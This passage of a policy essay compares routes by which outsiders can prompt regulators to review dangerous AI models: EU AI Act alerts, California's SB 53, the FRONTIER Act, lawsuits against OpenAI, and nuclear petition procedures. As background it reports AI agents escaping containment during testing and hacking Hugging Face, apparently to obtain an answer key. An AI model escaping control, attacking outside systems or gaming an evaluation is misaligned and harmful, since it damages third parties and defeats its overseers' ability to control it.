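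Once the alert is complete, the AI Office must either take one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from the developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, and the article explicitly lists a qualified alert as an occasion for doing so. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the measure.

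Under the Act, the Commission "may" use these powers but does not have to, so 31 experts who agree that a model is dangerous cannot start an investigation. They can require the AI Office to make a decision, but if it closes the alert, the implementing regulation does not require it to give reasons or tell the Board.

### What the experts can find out for themselves

The panel also has a separate power to seek information. A rapporteur, the member responsible for a particular task, can ask for a formal information request to be sent to a developer if at least one third of the members (20 of 60) agree. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office again has two weeks from a complete request to decide, weighing the need for the information against the developer's trade secrets. Here, though, it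 must explain a refusal. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests and its decisions.

This right is weaker than the voting threshold suggests. The Commission decides whether to appoint a rapporteur for a given task. Even when the AI Office considers a request justified, it "may" prepare the decision to send it, but does not have to. It can also withhold the developer's reply from the panel if it sees a foreseeable risk to data security or confidentiality. Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two of them, may read the documents the panel receives. If those documents supported an alert, most of the 31 members voting for it would apparently have to rely on their colleagues' account of the contents.

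The restrictions serve a purpose, because records of how a model behaves could include instructions for an attack, and developers will resist giving them to 60 experts who return to universities and consultancies. But a firm that has been attacked and has its own server logs might know more about a dangerous model than nearly all the experts entitled to issue an alert.

### When nobody answers

If the two weeks pass in silence, the implementing regulation attaches no consequence. It provides for neither a deemed denial nor a default start.

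The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives complainants stronger rights. A person who believes that someone has misused their personal data can complain to a national data protection authority. If the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not tell the person about its progress or outcome within three months, they can go to court under Article 78(2). The authority can meet the deadline with a progress letter, so the rule does not guarantee an investigation, but the authority cannot simply ignore the complaint. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, describes the AI Act's rights as limited compared with those under laws such as the GDPR.

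The GDPR rule is easier to apply because the complainant's own data is at stake. With a dangerous AI model, lawmakers might reasonably fear that thousands of people would file the same complaint. That concern doesn't apply to the scientific panel, which speaks for all its members when it sends an alert.

EU law does have a general remedy for inaction in Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). A claimant must first call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not defined its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. If the claimant wins, the court declares the failure to act unlawful, and the Commission must take the steps needed to comply.

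Few complainants about AI models would get that far. The claim succeeds only if the Commission had a duty to act, and a power that it "may" use is not a duty. A private claimant must also show that the missing act would have been addressed to it or would have concerned it directly and individually. If the Commission refuses to act, even that refusal defines its position and ends the claim for failure to act. The claimant would then have to challenge the refusal under another article, which has its own demanding conditions.

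*Star Fruit v Commission* (1989) illustrates the first limit. A Belgian banana trader sued the Commission for not bringing proceedings against France over its banana market rules. The Court of Justice held the claim inadmissible because the Commission had discretion over whether to start such proceedings. The case concerned a government, not a developer, but the reasoning is close to the American presumption in *Chaney*, and the word "may" in Article 90 gives grounds for applying it there.

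An unanswered alert would make a better claim, because the AI Office has a duty to decide. The attacked firm would still struggle to show that the decision concerned it individually, and the panel, a group of experts within the Commission's own structure, may not have the legal capacity to sue. A member state would be the most plausible claimant, since it need not show individual concern. After at least two months' notice and a court case, it could win what amounts to an order for the AI Office to decide. That decision would have been due in two weeks, and the Office could still choose to close the alert.

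A complainant can also go to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions but cannot compel them to act. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes a complaint from a member of the European Parliament that the code of practice for general-purpose models seemed to excuse developers from some of the Act's duties to record energy use. The Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be clearer. Such complaints can put useful pressure on the Commission, but they are unlikely to get a dangerous model examined quickly.

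### The year without a panel

The Commission had expected to rely heavily on alerts. Developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to use the panel's alerts to monitor models in the meantime. It believed the AI Office could act on them from August 2025, even with few formal tools.

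Nobody could issue an alert for ten of the twelve months that alerts were supposed to cover, because the expert panel that sends them had not been appointed. Applications to join the panel stayed open until 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*.

During the wait, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised the selection rules in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He objected that member states had insisted on national quotas: at least one expert from each country, if a suitable one applied, and four fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and its close partners. He doubted that every small country had a specialist in advanced models, and he wanted more people who had tested such models from outside the leading companies. Expertise matters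 especially for alerts, because a generalist is less likely than a specialist to recognise a new danger but has an equal vote.

### The first investigations

The AI Office started using its new powers within a month and, as far as the public record shows, without an alert. According to Mondaq's commentary, the Office issued its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set concerned the safety and security of models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

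Nothing in that account suggests that an outside complaint prompted the requests. The AI Office could see for itself which summaries were missing. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to a Commission official, the two developers told the office about that summer's hacking incidents before they became public. Requiring developers to report incidents can thus bring a regulator in faster than a complaint could, but it works less well for incidents that the developer has overlooked or would prefer to describe as minor.

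Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, met the panel on 9 October. On the same day, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that she had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. The panel has since contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. The experts therefore had some influence over what the inquiry examined, but the AI Office had already decided to open it.

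The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions no qualified alert. This is only weak evidence that there has been none, since the implementing regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to publish an alert. If there was none, the panel may have seen no need to gather 31 votes for an investigation that was already under way. The alert procedure will be better tested when the experts are worried about a model that doesn't worry the AI Office. The AI Office also keeps complaints confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has received or what happened to them.

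### Why the Commission keeps the choice

The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, justify central enforcement as a way to make the best use of expertise at EU level. This is a good argument for having one body supervise developers, since twenty-seven national authorities would compete for the same few specialists and might give a developer conflicting orders. It is a weaker reason for ignoring a complaint, because a central authority can receive complaints as easily as it can send requests.

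The European Commission's *Recital 170* adds that people whose rights an AI system has harmed already have effective remedies under other laws. The firm with the medical scans might be able to sue for damages, but a lawsuit would not open a review of the model.

Some critics think the Commission relies too much on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, for instance about computing power and test results, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations. More complaints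 would not provide that capacity, but they could help the AI Office decide which declarations to check first.

The Commission already gives complainants more rights in competition cases. If it intends to reject a formal complaint from a business with a legitimate interest, it must explain why and allow a response. If the complainant persists, the Commission must issue a decision that the complainant can challenge in court. It still sets its own priorities and rejects many complaints. Under a similar rule for alerts and complaints about AI models, the AI Office could still decline them but would have to explain why.

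The Commission's reasons would be especially valuable when a case is politically awkward. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies but may wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg adds that the cases could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. The Commission might delay because the replies are long and technical, or because it wants to avoid a dispute with Washington at that time, and an outsider with no right to an explanation could not tell which.

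## California and the wider United States: complaints to officials who may decline

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Office, so an outsider worried about an AI model has to interest an official who already has some power over the developer. For companies based in California, that is usually the state's attorney general, an elected lawyer who enforces consumer law and, since January 2026, the state's rules for advanced AI. He can demand documents and sue. Anyone can ask him to, but he may decline, and he doesn't have to say whether he is investigating.

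### What SB 53 gives outsiders

California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". A report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public and has no duty to answer them.

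Few outsiders will have an incident that qualifies. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so if a runaway agent broke into a firm's servers without injuring anyone, the firm would need to fit the incident into another category. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Eleven wrong doses for children would fall far below that threshold. Another category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, which an outside firm would have little way of knowing about.

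Outsiders also can't see what others have reported, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the emergency office and the attorney general must publish annual summaries, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains.

SB 53 gives stronger rights to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the company retaliates, they can sue. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators dropped contractors from these protections. The EU's whistleblower tool is open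 to contractors. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. If a developer ignores its framework but no critical safety incident follows, the emergency office's channel doesn't apply, and an outsider can only write to the attorney general. The statute sets no procedure for such a letter, which would be a report of a concern, in the sense used earlier, rather than a petition.

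### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter with developers but does little more for outsiders. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, the state's attorney general enforces the law in court. The act gives private parties no right to sue.

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create a public reporting channel at the Department of Commerce. As in California, the responsible official "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review everyone else's. The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, because it counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The firm with the hacked servers could therefore file a report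 that clearly qualified, but the official would not have to review it.

The more useful change for outsiders is that state attorneys general might also read their incident reports. Those who opted in to receive the reports could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. One report could therefore reach many officials who can decide whether to act. The federal Attorney General could still take over by suing over the same violations, which would pause the state's case.

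The bill would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety practices at least every six months. If the verifier concludes from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A university researcher with good evidence might do better to send it to the verifier than to the government, because the verifier's conclusion would have automatic consequences. But the verifier would have no duty to consider the evidence, and the developer would pay its fees.

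The bill treats developers and outsiders most unequally on emergency orders. The Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to grant or deny the application within 14 days. Nobody outside the company would have a matching right to apply for an order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says this procedure would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds, so an outsider couldn't ask another agency to do it instead.

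The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblower protections, so it would do less for insiders than the sponsors' broader discussion draft, released in June. That draft included such protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### What the federal bill would displace

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

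Under the July bill, states could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers when it comes to reporting incidents, undergoing outside audits or disclosing risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Much of SB 53 falls within these areas. California's public reporting channel might survive, because the clause on incidents covers reports by developers and the channel requires nothing from developers. A state law that let outsiders demand an audit probably would not survive. Laws that apply to businesses generally would remain, which matters for the lawsuits discussed below.

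Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, though she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so her version now has better prospects than his. Her version would let a state give outsiders a right to trigger a review, provided that someone, presumably a court, accepted that this right made the state's law more protective.

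### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required and had therefore violated SB 53, which had then been in force for about five weeks.

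*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put safeguards against misalignment in place before releasing a model. OpenAI's framework calls for these safeguards when a model reaches High in cybersecurity. They are meant to stop a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

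OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

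The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he had read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own. The group also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

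That last objection is hard to answer because SB 53 holds a developer to rules it writes itself, which works only if the developer can't also decide afterwards what those rules mean. OpenAI may well have always intended the narrower reading, but it announced that reading alongside a model that would not have complied without it. A court could decide what the framework required, and an investigator with access to the test results could assess the finding on autonomy. Under SB 53, neither could happen unless the attorney general took up the case.

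His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors have good reasons not to comment, since a public investigation can damage an innocent company and can warn a guilty one to be careful with its records. But the Midas Project could not tell whether anyone had read its allegation, rejected it or begun to act on it. The office does not appear to have announced any action over the release since then, and news reports of its November lawsuit against OpenAI mention neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor SB 53.

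### The 2023 complaint about GPT-4

An earlier complaint about OpenAI seemed to fare better. On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate OpenAI over GPT-4, released two weeks earlier. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The group argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, citing in part OpenAI's own account of the model's dangers. It wanted the FTC to halt further commercial releases and require independent assessments before any new ones.

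In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked how the company dealt with false statements about real people, and asked about a security lapse in March that had exposed some users' data.

The FTC never said that the complaint led to its investigation. The data leak, which happened before the complaint, was an obvious reason to investigate. FTC officials were already publicly warning companies about generative AI, and Italy's data protection authority had acted against ChatGPT within a day of the complaint. The FTC's demand focused on ordinary consumer harms, while the group had asked for something much closer to a safety review. OpenAI kept selling GPT-4, and the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry.

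Even if the complaint did prompt the investigation, the group could not control its scope and had no right to learn the result. The public learned of the inquiry only because somebody gave the document to a newspaper. If the FTC had refused to investigate, the presumption in *Chaney* would have made the refusal very hard to challenge. The Midas Project made a narrower allegation based on a more specific legal duty, but it was in essentially the same position.

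### After Hugging Face: officials act on their own

Officials moved much faster after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not sign the letter.

The 15 asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and internal warnings about testing. They demanded that it protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked it to stop evaluations that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. The request to preserve material had some legal force, because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit. OpenAI could refuse the request to stop testing, because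 it was not a court order.

No petition prompted the letter. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the FBI, and the attorneys general relied on press reports and what the two companies had published. This let them act within weeks, but on incomplete information. They wrote that the agents had attacked to steal an answer key. METR, which had access to OpenAI's records, later concluded that this was probably not the main motive.

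The letter's outcome may depend on politics. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats gained the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, three of the states that signed it. The new attorneys general can pursue the matter or drop it, and nobody outside their offices can require them to do either.

California followed with a formal investigation and a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. The subpoena let Bonta demand answers that no outsider could. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the state's complaint. OpenAI had published only six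 cases in September, though the two figures may use different definitions and cover different periods, and the 80 cases are not all confirmed attacks. The larger figure became public through an official with the power to ask for it. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered other detailed questions.

### The state's lawsuit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

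Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models. He also claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a whole community or a large number of people. Lawyers have used public nuisance against polluters and opioid companies, but applying it to the testing of an AI model is new. OpenAI could argue that most of the danger Bonta describes has not yet materialised.

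The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI operates, the return of money it gained unlawfully, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every user who saw a misleading statement would make it vastly larger. The court orders matter most for safety, because a judge could require the kind of outside supervision that no California statute lets a member of the public request.

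OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general.

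The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations during tests. Such complaints will always arise when enforcement depends on one official's choice of target. A rule that automatically triggered a review after certain incidents would treat developers more evenly.

Bonta also had reasons not to sue. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and under budget projections that money helps turn the state's deficit into a surplus. He sued anyway, which is evidence that a gatekeeper with a stake in an industry won't always protect it. But he did so after a famous attack with an identifiable victim. The Midas Project's allegation involved no known victim, and a review is most useful before there is one. There is no evidence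 that investigating GPT-5.3-Codex in February would have prevented the July attack, which involved other models.

State officials may be more receptive to outsiders with more everyday concerns. The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it gave dangerous medical advice. The hospital pharmacists could offer those states their eleven cases as evidence, which is easier than persuading an official to start a new lawsuit.

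### Asking a court directly

On 12 November, four days before California sued, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed their own suit in the same court, without going through an official. The nonprofits are seeking to block Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports their central allegation, that the companies knowingly built potentially catastrophic technology that they can't reliably control. The groups say the danger is growing as developers hand AI research over to AI. The companies did not immediately comment.

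No law entitles these groups to a review of the models. A lawsuit could give them part of what a review would, because plaintiffs whose case survives the early stages can usually demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But the groups must first show that they are entitled to sue.

The UCL, on which Bonta relies, is an obvious basis for a case like this. He can sue under it without showing that he was harmed, and so can district attorneys and some city attorneys. An outsider he has turned down can therefore try those offices. But a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice.

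Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public, even if they had not been injured. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and collecting settlements, and voters tightened the rule through a ballot measure, Proposition 64. This history shows the risk of letting anyone start a legal process, although a right to request a safety review would be harder to exploit if the requester had no claim to money.

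Campaign groups seldom lose money in the ordinary sense, but the California Supreme Court made it easier for them to sue in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). It held that diverting staff time to respond to a harmful practice can count as losing money or property. The association, which represents doctors, had spent more than 200 hours of staff time investigating the insurer Aetna's policy of pressing doctors not to refer patients outside its network, and advising doctors on how to respond. The organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

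This is much more generous than the federal rule in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, which doesn't let organisations rely on such spending for standing. California's courts don't have to follow the federal limits on standing, so the nonprofits have a strong reason to sue there. If the developers moved the case to federal court and the groups failed the federal test, that court would normally have to send the case back to state court.

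The developers could still raise serious objections to a UCL claim. They could say the groups diverted nothing, because spending money on a campaign for safer AI is the normal work of an organisation founded for that purpose. Public Citizen, a consumer group with many other causes, might have a better answer if it can name the projects it dropped. The groups would also have to connect their spending to each defendant. That looks easier with OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident, than with a developer that has had no comparable public incident.

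The groups must then identify something unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Their evidence includes years of public warnings by AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suggested there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. These warnings support the claim that the companies knew of the danger, but make it harder to argue that they hid it. An unlawfulness claim might be more promising, because California courts have often let UCL plaintiffs rely on statutes they could not enforce directly. A group with standing might therefore argue that a developer broke SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general. If the court rejected that argument, allegations like the Midas Project's could reach a judge without the attorney general's involvement.

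The nonprofits would find it harder than the state to sue over a public nuisance. In California a private party can do so only if it has suffered a special injury of its own, and the catastrophe the nonprofits fear would harm everyone. Hugging Face would be in a much stronger position to sue.

The requested remedy may be the biggest obstacle. California judges can decline to use the UCL to settle complex policy questions, and whether five companies should stop developing AI is an especially large one. An order requiring independent tests before a particular model's next training run would be easier to defend and closer to a safety review. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so these five did not have to respond before mid-December 2026.

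## Nuclear plants and cars: petitions the regulator may refuse

California's attorney general never had to tell the Midas Project whether he had read its allegation, but two older American safety regulators must answer outsiders who petition them. Anyone may petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to act against a nuclear plant, and any interested person may petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a possible defect in a car. Either agency can refuse but must explain why in writing, and courts will hardly ever examine whether the explanation is sound.

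### How a nuclear petition proceeds

Section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations currently lets any person petition the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to take other suitable action (eCFR, *Requests for action under this subpart*). The petitioner must specify the action and set out the facts behind it. Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, pointed out to the agency's commissioners that petitioners don't need to show that the plant affects them, use any particular format or even mention the rule. She was general counsel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, and thought the process worked well.

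NRC staff first screen the petition. Under the agency's guidance, they are to handle a safety concern by other means if the petition doesn't ask for enforcement, and they can turn away an issue the agency has already reviewed. A review board of managers and technical staff then offers the petitioner a meeting or conference call, and recommends whether to accept the petition, reject it or combine it with another. If the agency accepts it, the director of the responsible office issues a proposed decision, takes comments and makes the final decision.

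The director must act "within a reasonable time", so there is no fixed deadline. Staff have targets of 90 days to acknowledge or close the petition, 120 more for the proposed decision, and 45 after the comment period for the final one. These add up to more than eight months, not counting the comment period, and managers can extend them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) examined four petitions and found that staff had missed various targets by 7 to 56 days. These delays are far shorter than the six years of silence over the Snake River dams.

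Petitioners cannot appeal a refusal within the NRC. The commissioners have 25 days to decide whether to review it for abuse of discretion, but they don't accept requests to do so. Some petitioners told the inspector general that the staff judging their petition had made the decision it challenged. The agency says the process isn't meant for appeals. But a petition about an unsafe plant often implies that the NRC missed something, and the people who may have missed it are poorly placed to judge the petition.

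### Why Pilgrim Watch had to petition

The Atomic Energy Act gives outsiders a stronger right when the NRC grants, suspends, revokes or amends a licence. "Any person whose interest may be affected" can then request a hearing. The case goes to a licensing board, a panel of judges within the agency, which can take evidence and rule on disputed issues. But the right exists only once the NRC has opened a proceeding, and the agency decides what that proceeding covers.

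In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered some American reactors to install more reliable vents, which release pressure before it damages the structure around the reactor. It also ordered better instruments for the pools that hold used fuel. Pilgrim Watch, which represents people living near the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, thought the orders should also require less fuel in the pools and filters on the vents, so that opening them wouldn't release radioactive material. The orders changed the plant's licence, so Pilgrim Watch requested hearings.

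In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), the commissioners refused to give Pilgrim Watch a hearing. They relied on *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), in which an appeals court let the agency limit such a hearing to whether it should uphold its own order. A neighbour can get a hearing by arguing that an order would make the plant more dangerous, but not by arguing that the order should require more. Pilgrim Watch argued that if the orders were overturned, the NRC would have to issue stronger ones or close the plant. The commissioners answered that the plant would keep operating under the old rules.

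They had a reasonable defence of the limit. Lawsuits over extra measures could delay the ones already ordered, and companies would be less willing to agree to improvements if agreeing exposed them to lawsuits over further ones. Even so, it is odd that the neighbours would have had broader hearing rights if the NRC had proposed to make the plant less safe.

Two environmental groups ran into the same division in 2023. They asked for the immediate shutdown of a reactor at Diablo Canyon in California because tests on its pressure vessel, the steel container around the fuel, had long been postponed. They also requested a hearing on a 2003 staff decision that had extended the testing schedule. The commissioners refused the hearing and sent the shutdown request to their staff without acting on it, according to ABC News' *Environmentalists suffer another setback*. The plant's operator said it was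 in full compliance.

### How often petitions succeed

A majority of the licensing board told Pilgrim Watch that it could file a petition under section 2.206 instead. One judge, Alan Rosenthal, questioned whether this was a "realistic alternative" to a hearing. The board had already asked the agency's staff to list every petition since 1975 that had won the substantive relief it sought.

The staff went through 387 directors' decisions and listed 142 of them. In the NRC Licensing Board's June 2012 *Memorandum and Order*, the judges complained that the list was not what they had asked for. It included petitions that the agency had denied but had prompted some action, and others where the staff had already acted. The agency had granted only two petitions in full. One alleged that Diablo Canyon's owner had broken antitrust conditions in its licences. The NRC waited for a court to rule on related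 issues, then told the company to submit a report on how it was complying.

Ginsberg gave later figures. By her count, the agency had dealt with 412 petitions between 1975 and February 2018:

| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at least in part | 95 | 23% |
| Denied, but the staff took some action on the subject | 51 | 12% |
| Denied | 266 | 65% |

She concluded that 35% of petitions led to action, which is probably too high. If her second category resembles the staff's 2012 list, it includes action that would have happened without the petitions. Her total also seems to leave out petitions that the staff rejected at screening. It is only 25 higher than the board's mid-2012 total, yet the inspector general counted 38 petitions filed in the four financial years from 2013 to 2016.

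None of those 38 petitions led to an order. Ginsberg objected that an order is the most extreme form of relief, and that the lack of orders is a poor measure of whether the process works. She has a point, since a plant that repairs a pump after a telephone call from the NRC is as safe as one that repairs it under an order. To show that this happens, though, the agency would need to record such repairs and what prompted them, and the inspector general found that the agency had never done the periodic assessments of the process that it promised in 2003. The staff also found their own criteria hard to apply. For example, they could reject a petition if a "proceeding" was under way, but nobody had clearly defined the word.

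### Millstone and Indian Point

The best-known petition followed by real change is probably the one about the Millstone plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the plant, had found that the company routinely moved all of a reactor's fuel into the storage pool during refuelling, although its safety analysis assumed that only about a third would normally be moved. He raised this inside the company for years. In August 1995 he and a campaign group, We the People, petitioned the NRC. That December the agency required the company to show, before restarting the reactor, that it would run the reactor in line with its licence. The reactor never ran again, and in 1997 the NRC fined the company $2.1 million over wider failings at Millstone.

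It is hard to say how much of this the petition achieved, because the agency's inspector general was also investigating and *Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. Although he was formally an ordinary petitioner, he also had an insider's documents and technical knowledge, which no neighbour of the plant could have obtained.

Riverkeeper, an environmental group on the Hudson River, had less success. Two months after the 11 September 2001 attacks, it petitioned the NRC to shut the Indian Point plant north of New York City until the plant was better protected against terrorists. It also asked for a no-fly zone and safer storage for the used fuel. The NRC rejected the main requests a year later, citing the security measures it had already ordered, and Riverkeeper went to court.

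Joette Lorion asked the NRC to suspend the licence of a reactor near Miami, and the agency refused. In *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a challenge to such a refusal belongs in a federal appeals court rather than a trial court, but it did not hold that the appeals court must examine whether the refusal was right. On the same day, the Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney*, which established a presumption against courts reviewing an agency's refusal to enforce. Appeals courts have since applied that presumption to nuclear petitions.

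In *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004), the court dismissed a challenge to the NRC's refusal of a petition. Section 2.206 requires the director to give reasons but doesn't list any circumstances in which he must grant a petition, so a judge has little to measure a refusal against. Riverkeeper relied on the exception that *Chaney* had left open for an agency that has abdicated its duties. The court rejected this argument because the NRC had plainly been working on security since the September 11 attacks. A petitioner would need evidence of near-total neglect to meet the exception, and an agency can avoid appearing that neglectful by doing a moderate amount of work.

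### Faster hearings, unchanged petitions

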